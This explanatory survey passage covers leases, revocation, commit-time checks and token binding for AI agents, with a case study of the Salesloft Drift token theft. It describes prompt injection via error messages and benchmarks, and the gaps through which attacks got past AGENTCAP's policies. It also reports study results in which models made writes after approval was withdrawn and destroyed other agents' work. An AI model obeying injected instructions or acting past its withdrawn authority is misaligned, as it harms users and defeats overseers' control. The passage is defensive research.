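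### What renewal gives back

Short leases are much less useful if renewal is automatic. If the release agent gets 50 calls at a time and renews whenever it runs out, then at two calls a second it renews every 25 seconds. After fifteen minutes it has made 1,800 calls, as many as with the original token. The limit still helps once somebody revokes the grant, because the agent can then make at most 50 more calls, but it doesn't stop a misled agent that no one has noticed.

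The budgets have the same weakness over longer periods. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the agent starts with at most 600 units and gains 5 a minute, so over 24 hours it can spend up to 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units without anyone's approval. Zhang and Zhang recommend that unused authority decay, since otherwise it tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. But they point out that an agent can regain it by repeating the behavior that first earned it.

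The protection a lease renewal provides depends on what the issuer checks. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers in which each machine regularly sends a signed message about the state of its hardware security device. A machine gets a new lease if its report is clean and is removed otherwise. It counts the lease from the moment it sent the message and subtracts a safety margin, so it stops before any coordinator treats the lease as expired. This design addresses crashes and tampering, but an injected instruction changes neither the hardware nor its report, so a misled agent on a healthy machine would keep its lease.

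PORTICO's rule is stricter about what can justify renewal. After a grant closes, the agent can regain the same access only after a new trusted event, such as a new phase of work or a person's approval. Human approval is not a dependable check if requests come often. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts.

For the release agent, the company could have the issuer check with the job scheduler that the release is still in progress, and refuse to renew beyond thirty minutes in any case. The agent can't fake the scheduler's response, and nobody has to approve renewals by hand. Renewals would also stop soon after the release ends, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that an expired token may already have created another token or started a job that continues without it. If an error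 message misled the agent in the first minute, it would still pass every scheduler check until the release was over. Until then, only the limits on its operations, resources and number of calls would restrict what it could do.

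## What happens when authority ends before the action does?

Suppose someone notices at 14:03 that an error message has misled the release agent, whose AWS credential works until 14:15. The company decides to revoke the agent's authority, but the decision has no effect until it reaches the software that checks the credential. By then the agent may have queued a job or created a new key that works without the old credential.

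### How long revocation takes

A revoked credential stops working when it expires or when the news reaches whoever checks it, whichever happens first:

longest exposure = the smaller of (remaining lifetime) and (time for the news to reach the checker)

If nothing checks for revocation, only the lifetime counts, which leaves the release agent twelve minutes.

The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, which creates a credential for each approved change and uses it on the agent's behalf, detects revocations much faster. It polls a central revocation service every five seconds and keeps a local copy of the answer. Its developers queued approved requests, revoked them, and timed how long the broker took to start rejecting them all. The average was about half the polling interval, as expected if revocations arrive at random times.

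| | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Calls in the longest case, at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900-second AWS credential, left to expire | 450 seconds, if revocation comes at a random moment | 900 seconds | 1,800 |
| Broker that polls every five seconds | 2.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 10 |

The broker's figures cover only approvals that it has not yet acted on. It checks for revocation before it creates an AWS credential, and AWS then accepts that credential for 900 seconds, even if the approval is revoked during that time.

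The broker also can't revoke approvals individually. Each approval contains the revocation number that was current when the approval service signed it, and the broker rejects any approval with an old number. This avoids long revocation lists, but if the company raises the number to stop one agent, it invalidates every pending approval, and the other agents have to apply again.

The five-second delay is partly a choice, because the broker could nearly remove it by looking up the revocation status on every request. When the broker had no fresh local copy and had to do this lookup, the check took a median of 2.4 milliseconds, compared with about 137 milliseconds for all the work the broker adds to an AWS change. The developers worry about the load on the revocation service if thousands of brokers query it often, so a lookup on every request would suit a small deployment better than a large one.

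A grant can outlast any single credential. If the news takes five seconds to reach the issuer, the issuer might create a new 900-second credential just before it arrives, which would give the agent up to 905 seconds. This matches the allowance for outdated authority that Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest:

possible calls = calls per second × (time to live + delay)

### Cutting off a credential that AWS has already issued

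According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, a temporary credential stays valid until it expires and nobody can revoke it. But AWS evaluates the credential's permissions on every request, so a company can end access early by removing those permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* uses the word "revoke", but it too describes changing the permissions of the user or role.

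The usual change for a role is to add a rule named `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`, which denies every action to credentials created before a chosen time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the rule applies to everyone who uses the role. If the release agent shares its role with nine other agents, all ten lose access.

The other nine agents can request new credentials and continue, but so can the release agent, because the rule does not cover credentials created after the cut-off. The company therefore has to stop the issuer from issuing new credentials to the release agent, for example by removing it from the role's trust policy, before denying the older ones. Otherwise, the agent could get a new credential in between. Giving each agent a separate role would avoid interrupting the other nine, and an AWS security post describes policies that end only particular users'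 sessions.

The rule compares the cut-off with the creation time that AWS records for a temporary credential. Requests signed with a user's long-term key have no such time, so the rule does not affect them, as AWS points out. If the release agent had found a long-term key in a file, revoking the role's sessions would not disable it.

### Revoking one link in a chain

Revocation becomes harder when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the release agent and a security agent have each delegated to the same log reader, which uses a summarizer run by another company. The first company then withdraws the release agent's delegation to the log reader.

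A simple rule that revokes the log reader and everything below it would revoke too much, because the security agent still authorizes the log reader. If the security agent had never delegated to the log reader, both the log reader and the summarizer should lose their authority. But a company that can revoke access only in its own systems would miss the summarizer.

Liu and colleagues define the correct result using the paths that lead from a trusted starting point to each agent:

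agents to revoke = agents reachable before the change − agents still reachable after it

An agent loses its authority only if every delegation path to it used the withdrawn link. When a company withdraws several links, it has to remove them all before recalculating. If it withdrew both delegations to the log reader but checked each one separately, it would revoke no agent's authority, because each check would leave the other delegation in place. In tests of 39,991 sets of two to four links in random networks, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

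Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one parent. Their rule kept the shared agent working in all 320 withdrawals where another parent still authorized it, while revoking the whole branch stopped it every time. Revocation limited to one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where it should have reached another.

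The rule scored perfectly because it was also used to define the right answer. The share of workflows with shared agents, where simpler methods go wrong, is more informative. It was over half, although the researchers designed these workflows themselves. The rule also assumes that one surviving delegation is enough, but a payment that needs the consent of two parents should stop if either consent is lost.

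VERA determines who should lose authority but relies on other software to communicate the revocation. An agent might be offline when its parent loses authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, address this by checking an agent's whole line of descent whenever it attempts a protected action, so the revocation takes effect at its next attempt, however late that is. They also treat an agent restored from a backup as a new agent that needs new authorization. Otherwise, restoring last week's version of an agent could accidentally bring back permissions revoked since then and the budget it had already spent.

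### When the revocation service is unreachable

A checker that cannot reach the revocation service must either allow calls (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). If it fails open, the delay in the exposure formula has no limit, and a revoked credential works until it expires. An attacker who can interrupt the checker's network connection could therefore keep using the revoked credential until then.

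At its higher assurance levels, the *Sovereign Execution Broker* fails closed when it loses its connection. Its local copy of the revocation status expires after five seconds, and the broker then rejects every request until the connection returns.

The drawback is that an outage of the revocation service also stops the agents. At 99.9 percent availability, agents could not make changes for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and people would have to use the broker's emergency route for anything urgent.

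The right choice depends on what the calls can do. The release agent can probably keep reading build logs for a few extra minutes, but a payment agent should stop. Short lifetimes make failing open safer, because a two-minute credential limits the extra exposure to two minutes. They also make agents depend more on the issuer. If the issuer is down too, the agent will stop within two minutes even though the checker allows its calls.

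### Work that is already in a queue

A task can still change something after a company has cancelled it, revoked its token and seen the agent's process exit. Suppose the release agent submitted a publishing job to a queue. The queue accepted the job while the agent had authority, so a worker on another machine may carry it out later using its own credential.

The protocol in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses two stages to handle actions that outlast their authority. It first ends the authority at its source, so that nobody can derive anything new from it. It then places a *fence* at every service where the work could take effect, after which the service rejects any work that depends on the revoked authority. Work accepted before the fence may still finish, but the service has to account for it.

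The protocol also matches every message sent between services with a record of what happened to it, because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is still travelling between them. A shared worker may continue if someone else has also authorized it, but it must first switch explicitly to that other authority. Otherwise it could finish the revoked work while appearing to do a valid job.

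The result is "finished", "not finished" or "unknown", and a timeout never counts as "finished". If a service offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, the result stays "unknown".

In the prototype's tests, a scheduled job still took effect in both runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in a run where it ended the authority at the source but placed no fence. With fences, the target rejected the late job, even after a restart. The tests show why the fence is necessary, but they covered only a few constructed cases with no outside providers, so they give little evidence of how often late jobs cause harm.

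### One complete approval at the moment of the write

A fence works because the target checks authority when it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this *commit-time authorization* and defines what the target has to verify:

- The approval is still in force and covers this exact change.
- The facts it depended on, such as the version of a record, are still current.
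- Any steps that had to come first are finished.
- The request matches the approved target, operation and content.
- The agent is still allowed to act by this route, for example because nobody has cancelled its branch of the work.

Suppose an agent has approval to change ticket 42 in a support system but requests a change to ticket 99. The approval is in force and neither ticket has changed, so a check only for outdated information would allow the request. The request fails because the approval does not cover ticket 99.

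A less obvious failure combines two approvals. A manager gives approval 3 when ticket 42 is at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version. The manager then revokes approval 4 but leaves approval 3 in place:

| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

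A program that checks the columns separately finds a "yes" in each and allows the change, even though no approval in force covers version 8. Each "yes" is genuine and current, but they don't all come from the same approval. The program needed to check that a single approval met every condition.

Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to name the approval it belongs to, and the target accepts the evidence only if all the names match. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, shows that an accepted change always has a live approval for the current version, provided the services issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. The combined approval appeared only in purpose-built test cases, so it is unclear how often real systems make this mistake.

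An outdated approval does not block a change if another complete approval covers the change. If a second manager had approved the change at version 8, the target could rely on that approval and ignore the other two.

### A reservation used up by the write

The check and the write have to happen in one indivisible step, because otherwise someone could withdraw the approval between them. This is fairly easy if one service stores both the tickets and the approvals, because it can lock the records, check them and make the change. If separate services store them, the ticket service can't lock the approval.

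In Santos-Grueiro's tests with two services, an agent's software reread both immediately before the write. This caught approvals that were already gone, but it missed every approval withdrawn after the check. The solution is a *reservation*, a very short lease for one write:

1. The approval service checks the approval and issues a signed reservation. It names the approval, the exact change and the ticket's version, and contains an expiry time and a single-use number.
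2. The ticket service checks that the reservation matches the request, that the ticket is still at that version and that the reservation has not expired.
3. In one database transaction, the ticket service marks the number as used and changes the ticket. If either part fails, neither takes effect.

The number prevents a second use, but if the manager withdraws the approval after the first step, the write can still go through. The reservation has its own lifetime, so it leaves a small version of the original revocation problem:

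longest time from reservation to write = reservation lifetime + 2 × clock error

With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to a millisecond, this is 1.002 seconds. To stop the write immediately, the company would need revocable reservations or a single transaction coordinated across both services.

A reservation can also be too short. With sixteen workers changing different records on cloud machines, about 96 percent of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. When one desktop program ran all sixteen workers, almost no attempts finished within 100 milliseconds, because 342 milliseconds typically passed before the program used a reservation. A company should measure this delay in its own system before choosing a reservation lifetime.

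If all sixteen workers try to change the same record, only one succeeds, however long the reservations last. Its write creates a new version of the record, while the other fifteen reservations still refer to the old one.

### Approvals that fail in real products

Santos-Grueiro found seventeen security advisories about agent products that did something their approval did not cover. The vendors have since fixed all of these problems. In twelve, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, one product showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments, and another accepted an approval for one machine as permission to run a command on a different machine. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a relevant change. For instance, someone could rewrite a script after the user approved it but before the agent ran it.

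Shorter leases might have helped in the five cases by leaving less time for a change, but they would not have helped in the twelve where the approval and the action never matched. The advisories do not show how common either problem is, because thirteen of them concern one product, the open-source agent OpenClaw.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

An agent could in principle notice that its approval has gone and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on eighteen tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool with which it could check the status. The table shows how often each model completed the task by making an unauthorized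 change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.

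The results without a signal look worse than they are because in 22 of each model's 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would have acted without authorization. In the other 14 runs, the agent could have found the change by reading the records again, but four of the models still made between 8 and 13 unauthorized changes each. Fable made 6 in the 11 runs it answered.

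Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. They helped Qwen less, mostly because it often sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did in 12.

Ordinary measures of success can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and withdrew the approval just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all three tasks and still received full marks, because the benchmark scores only the final contents of the database.

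In the coding tasks, agents had to fix a bug and publish the fix. After the owner silently withdrew approval for production, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published there in all twelve runs where the release service did not check the approval. When the service did check, it blocked every attempt. The agents then published to a separately approved staging area in eleven of the twelve runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so agents without such advice might recover less often. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence about recovery.

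In LangChain, a widely used agent framework, the model could not have prevented some of the unauthorized changes, however carefully it checked the ticket. After the model reads a ticket and requests a write, LangChain pauses until a person approves it, then executes the write without rereading the ticket or giving the model another turn. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain applied all 28 writes without authority. In matching runs, an adapter that checked the evidence refused all 28.

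Those refusals follow from the adapter's policy, so the agents' behavior afterwards is more informative. In all 20 runs with the four larger models, the agent reread the ticket before trying again. Across those runs, the agents later made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

The check also refused harmless work. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to any field, even one the agent had never read, invalidated the approval. When a model requested two writes together, the first created a new version and invalidated the approval for the second. Agents then needed a new approval for a change that a person had just accepted, which could add to the prompts that people approve without reading. A policy that tracked only the fields relevant to the change would avoid some of these refusals.

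### One approval, two payments

An agent can also repeat an action after it has used up its approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The agent gets a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent tries again, and the issuer, which records only that the first token is spent, issues a new one. The user pays twice, although each token was used only once.

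Agents often face this situation. In 10,152 test runs where an action's outcome was unclear, models proposed an equivalent action again 39.8 percent of the time. The rate was highest after a lost confirmation (58 percent) and lowest after a delegation or restart (24 percent).

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the user's approval and the action it covers. It links a request for a second token to the same record. The record moves through three states: *issued*, *prepared* and *committed*. CapLease marks the record as prepared before calling the target, and as committed when the target confirms the action.

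This also settles what happens if the user revokes the approval at the same moment. If the revocation reaches the record before the system has prepared it, the action cannot begin. If it arrives later, the system finishes the action or finds out whether it has already happened.

After a crash, the system repeats the call with the same *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the target recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted processes, no action happened twice as long as the target honored the key. Duplicates did occur with a target that ignored it, so a bank that doesn't accept such keys could still make the payment twice.

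A server that kept the same records without sending the agent a detailed token worked equally well, so the protection comes from the permanent record. The hard part is recognizing that two requests mean the same thing, for example when one gives the amount as "500" and the other as "500.00". Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that went unrecognized from 13.9 to 0.9 percent.

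### Accounts and keys created during a lease

An agent may use its lease to create something that outlasts the lease. Suppose a coding agent has a ten-minute lease to set up a test environment and creates an account, a virtual machine and an access key. The lease ends on time, but the access key has its own lifetime, which may be unlimited.

A new resource can also be more powerful than the lease under which it was bought allows. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, so checks on the purchase alone would not reveal that the machine arrived with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

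Zhu and Wang therefore separate getting a resource from being allowed to use it. Trusted software first places whatever the provider returns in a vault that the agent cannot access. It then queries the provider for what the resource can do and compares the result with the task's limits. If the resource is within those limits, the agent gets a reference to it that works only through a broker, which checks on every use whether the original grant is still valid. When the grant ends, the reference stops working, even though the account or machine still exists and may cost money.

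The limits apply to everything the same owner controls, so an agent allowed one helper cannot register four free ones under different names. A refund doesn't restore the agent's allowance, because the credential may keep working after the provider returns the money.

In tests, the prototype accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorized container. These tests were small and checked the design against its own rules. The design works only if the agent never receives the provider's real credential. If a provider sends a new key straight to the agent, the company needs a gateway to intercept it. For a task like the release agent's, it is simpler to leave account and key creation out of the lease.

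### Work that another agent still owns

An agent with a valid lease can also interfere with another agent's unfinished work. For example, it might need a network port that another agent's server is using, and have the system privileges to shut that server down. Its general permission to stop processes does not settle whether it may stop that server.

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) uses leases to record who owns each file, port, process or share of a machine's capacity. Before an agent acts, a broker looks up the current owner and checks whether the owner's task is still healthy. If the action would harm that task, the broker offers an alternative such as another port, limits the action, or makes the agent wait. An authorized person can issue a single-use override for one operation.

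The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, in 60 conflicts. Models told to preserve other agents' work still destroyed it without authority in 73.3 percent of runs. LeaseGuard reduced this to zero, and the share of runs in which both the new task and the existing one succeeded rose from 21.7 to 91.7 percent.

Simpler controls did worse. A list of forbidden operations protected the existing work but blocked most of the new tasks. A lock that made agents take turns protected nothing, because each agent could still destroy the other's work during its turn. Larger models might follow the written instruction more reliably, but the study did not test this.

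When a LeaseGuard lease expires, an agent loses its claim to its own work, and other agents can do more to that work. This makes a missed renewal riskier than it is for a credential, where expiry reduces what the agent can do and is usually safe, if inconvenient. In one stress test, a healthy task missed its renewal, and the broker then allowed another agent to destroy it. Zhu and colleagues suggest reliable renewal, a grace period that takes the task's health into account, or a trusted supervisor that confirms whether the task has stopped.

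## What do these mechanisms stop when a token is stolen or the model is misled?

An attacker who wants a password from the release agent's build logs can copy the agent's AWS credential and read the logs from another machine. The attacker can also plant an instruction in an error message, so that the agent searches the logs itself and tries to pass on what it finds. Checking who is calling can stop the first attack, even though the stolen credential is valid, but not the second, because the caller is the agent that is supposed to use the credential.

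The release agent's three leases would leave a thief and a misled agent with the following:

| Lease | What a thief could copy from the agent | What the thief could do with it | What a misled agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued token for the build logs | An AWS credential | Read the whole folder for up to 15 minutes | Read the whole folder until the host program stops renewing the credential |
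| Capability token for the sub-agent | A macaroon | Read build 512 until 14:05 | Read build 512 until 14:05 |
| Adapter-enforced role for the status message | A pod token that only the adapter accepts | Post one status message to the release channel | Post one false status message to the release channel |

Expiry limits a thief more than a misled agent. The host program renews the AWS credential even for a misled agent, but a thief who has only the credential can't renew it. The macaroon expires at 14:05 for both because nobody renews it.

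Narrow scope limits a thief and a misled agent equally. Neither can use the AWS credential to delete logs or read another team's files.

If an adapter holds the chat service's credential, a thief can't steal it from the agent. A misled agent can still misuse the credential without seeing it, because the adapter will use it for any call that the role allows. Thieves can also target the credentials stored in the adapter, as a large theft in 2025 showed.

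### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift's systems held OAuth tokens for these connections. The *Trust Center* page of Drift's owner, Clari/Salesloft, summarizes what the security firm Mandiant found. An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

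Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), investigators at Google and Mandiant, published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* while the case was still open. They reported that the attacker used the tokens from as early as August 8 until at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20. A week later, the investigators found that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

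Drift is an AI product, but these accounts describe no attempt to mislead its model. The attacker used the tokens directly, and the same theft could have happened to any software that stores tokens for its customers.

Okta, which sells software for managing such tokens, argues that the real weakness was how long they lasted, and says that many were months old. A timeline from Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, supports this only in part:

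- **August 12, 22:14:** The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential and lists the kinds of records it contains.
- **August 13 and 14:** The attacker studies how Cloudflare's support cases are organized.
- **August 16:** The attacker counts the cases.
- **August 17, 11:11:** The attacker logs in from a new address and exports the text of the cases in three minutes and 22 seconds.

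A fifteen-minute token would have expired at 22:29 on the first evening, so this attacker could not have spent days preparing. But the final login and the export together took less than four minutes, so an attacker who already knew what to look for could have finished before the token expired. One of the attacker's programs was named "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that much of the work was automated and could be repeated at other companies.

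Short-lived access tokens would also have helped little if the attacker could renew them, and The Hacker News reports that the attacker took refresh tokens too. For Cloudflare, revocation came three days after the export.

A limit on the number of calls would have made the preparation harder, but not the export, which was a single bulk job. Narrower permissions look more promising, because Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, and that probably did not require permission to export the text of every support case. Cloudflare now recommends giving each outside product only the access it needs.

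Expiry would have helped most with the credentials contained in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched the exported cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers can end up pasting into support requests. It found no suspicious activity involving them and replaced them all. If those tokens had lasted ten minutes, nearly all would have expired before the attacker arrived. But expiry gives little protection against a thief who steals a fresh token and uses it immediately.

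SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers who enabled Drift made the security of their Salesforce data depend on Salesloft's AWS environment, which most had probably never considered. The attacker could therefore get in without any customer's own agent leaking anything. A company that lets an outside provider run its adapter accepts the same dependence.

If Salesforce had accepted each token only from Drift's network addresses, it would have blocked the requests that investigators saw. Clari/Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of addresses, while the attacker used rented servers and the anonymity network Tor. With that check, the attacker would have had to send the requests through Drift's own systems. That might have been possible, since the attacker had been inside them, but it would have been harder to hide and would have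 ended when Salesloft shut the attacker out.

### Tokens that need a matching key

A network address roughly indicates who is calling. A *sender-constrained token* uses cryptography instead, so a copy is useless without a private key that only the rightful holder has. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) advises services to use such tokens and names two ways to do it.

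The older way builds on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. In *mutual TLS* the client does too, by presenting a certificate and proving that it has the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, specify how to tie a token to that certificate:

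1. The client opens a mutual TLS connection to the issuer and requests a token.
2. The issuer computes a hash of the client's certificate, which is a short fingerprint of it, and puts the hash in the token.
3. The client opens a mutual TLS connection to the target system and sends the token.
4. The target computes the hash of the certificate on this connection and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, it rejects the call.

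A thief can copy the token and even the certificate, which is public, but can't open the connection without the private key. But the target has to ask for a certificate before it sees any token, so a company usually has to turn on mutual TLS for a whole service or give the protected part its own address.

DPoP, the extension that Hartman's broker uses, attaches the proof to each request instead of to the connection. The client creates a key pair, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe how the client then signs a new proof for every request. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

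A thief who records both the token and a proof can repeat the same request for a short time, ideally seconds or minutes. The target can prevent this by remembering each proof's identifier and refusing it the second time, but if the target runs on several servers, they need a shared record. An attacker who briefly controls the client could also sign proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later. The target can stop this by requiring every proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently sent to the client.

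Both methods depend on keeping the private key out of the attacker's reach. If Drift had stored its keys next to its tokens, the attacker could have taken both. A hardware security module, a device that signs data without ever releasing the key, would have prevented the theft of the keys. But Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code in the client's environment can still get new proofs signed while the client is online. With the keys in such a module, the attacker would have had to work through Drift's systems to use the stolen tokens.

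The same condition applies when a system ties a token to a *workload identity*, the identity that a platform assigns to a running program. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that accepts each token only from the agent it belongs to. When they simulated a thief who could also present the victim's identity, the stolen token worked. This confirmed what they had stated in advance, that the design relies on sound identity checks.

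The release agent's weak point could be its Kubernetes pod token, because anyone who copies the token file can present it. If a company ties the AWS credential or a macaroon to an identity that this token proves, a thief who can read the agent's files may get both the credential and the proof. A key kept in the host program, outside the sandbox where the agent runs code, is much safer.

None of this stops a misled agent, because the host program has the right key and signs requests that come from injected instructions as it signs any others.

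### When limits on time and number are not enough

The developers of *AGENTCAP*, the design in which a policy engine issues a signed token for each tool call, tested whether short, counted leases can contain a misled agent. They wrote a small scenario with an ordinary task and three malicious calls, and compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent has standing authority | All three malicious calls went through |
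| Limits on lifetime and number of calls only | Eight calls went through before the budget ran out |
| All of AGENTCAP's checks | The ordinary task succeeded and all three malicious calls failed |

Time limits and call limits apply equally to the user's calls and the attacker's. A lease that allows enough time and calls for the real work usually also leaves room for a malicious call. Tightening the lease helps only if the real work uses up the whole budget before the attacker's instruction takes effect. Even with a budget of one call, an agent that reads the injected instruction before doing the real work could use that call for the attacker.

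This is one scenario that the developers wrote themselves, and the number eight depends on the budget they chose. But the reason for the failure applies to any lease that limits only time and number, including a fifteen-minute AWS credential.

### AGENTCAP against injected instructions

The developers also tested AGENTCAP on two public benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and the developers used 949 versions in which the agent encounters an injected instruction. InjecAgent added 1,054 attacks that try to cause direct harm or extract private data. The developers ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks and attacks with and without AGENTCAP.

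For each AgentDojo domain, the researchers wrote a policy from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze it. The policy specified which purposes each tool could serve, which arguments were sensitive and which sources were untrusted. It did not look for the wording of particular attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded: without, with | User's task completed under attack: without, with | Net tasks lost when there was no attack |
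|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | 2 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% | 1 of 51 |

These reductions are large. The lost tasks came from calls that AGENTCAP refused because the agent had not completed a required earlier step, held permissions that could not be combined, or used a sensitive value that no trusted source supported. Few tasks were lost, possibly because the agent sees the reason for a refusal and can try another way.

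The researchers ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences, such as GPT-4o's slight improvement under attack on AgentDojo, could be chance. The gap between 45.63 and 5.09 percent is far too large to be chance.

The more serious limitation is that the attacks were not adapted to AGENTCAP, because they came from the benchmarks, whose designers knew nothing about it. An attacker who knew the policy could look for a sensitive argument that its author had forgotten to protect. The researchers also knew the users' tasks when they wrote the policies, but a company would not have that advantage when its users ask for something new.

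With GPT-4o, about 48 of the AgentDojo attacks and 91 of the InjecAgent attacks still succeeded. They fall into three groups:

- **Attacks that only needed a reply.** The attacker wanted the model to write something to the user, so there was no tool call to block.
- **Unprotected arguments.** The attacker chose a value that the policy did not list as sensitive.
- **Unlabeled sources.** The policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

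AGENTCAP can't account for all of GPT-5.4's zeros. It can't block a misleading reply, so the model itself must have resisted the attacks that asked for one. The gaps in the policies were presumably still there, since the researchers did not change the policies in response to results. The attacks don't seem to have led GPT-5.4 to take the harmful actions those gaps allowed, but a different attack might have.

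### How much of this comes from the token?

AGENTCAP runs several checks before the engine issues a short-lived signed token. The developers did not run the benchmarks with individual checks turned off, so each check's exact contribution is unknown. The design and the remaining attacks suggest that the token itself contributed little to stopping attacks.

When the policy engine refuses a payment because the recipient appears only in untrusted text, the attack fails before the engine issues a token. If the engine does not detect this, it issues a valid token for one transfer, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

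AGENTCAP blocks any tool call that lacks a token, so in the attacks that used unprotected arguments and unlabeled sources, the agent must have held a valid, narrow, short-lived token for the call the attacker wanted. The token's limits worked correctly but did not stop these attacks.

Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls and their arguments, had about the same attack success rate with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, though it completed fewer tasks. This also suggests that the decision about each call matters more than the signed object that records it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking where arguments came from, because the engine's rules on purposes, earlier steps and forbidden combinations may also have blocked many attacks.

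The token gives more protection when one agent passes authority to another or when someone tries to reuse the token. In separate tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. Those tests used only a few prepared cases, and the two benchmarks do not measure this kind of attack.

A company could therefore get much of the protection against a misled agent without capability tokens. Every call passes through the adapter, which can check where the arguments came from if the agent's software tracks what the model has read. AWS can't make this check when the agent uses an AWS credential directly, because it receives only the request.

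### What a compromised sub-agent can reach

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls what a model writes, which is a stricter assumption than the benchmarks make. They ask whether the surrounding software still keeps the agent within its delegated authority. They consider four threats: an agent that misuses its authority, a stolen token, an agent that gains more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent.

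They first looked at what popular tools for building agents prevent by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats. MCP partially protected against stolen tokens, because it ties each token to one server, but did not prevent the other three.

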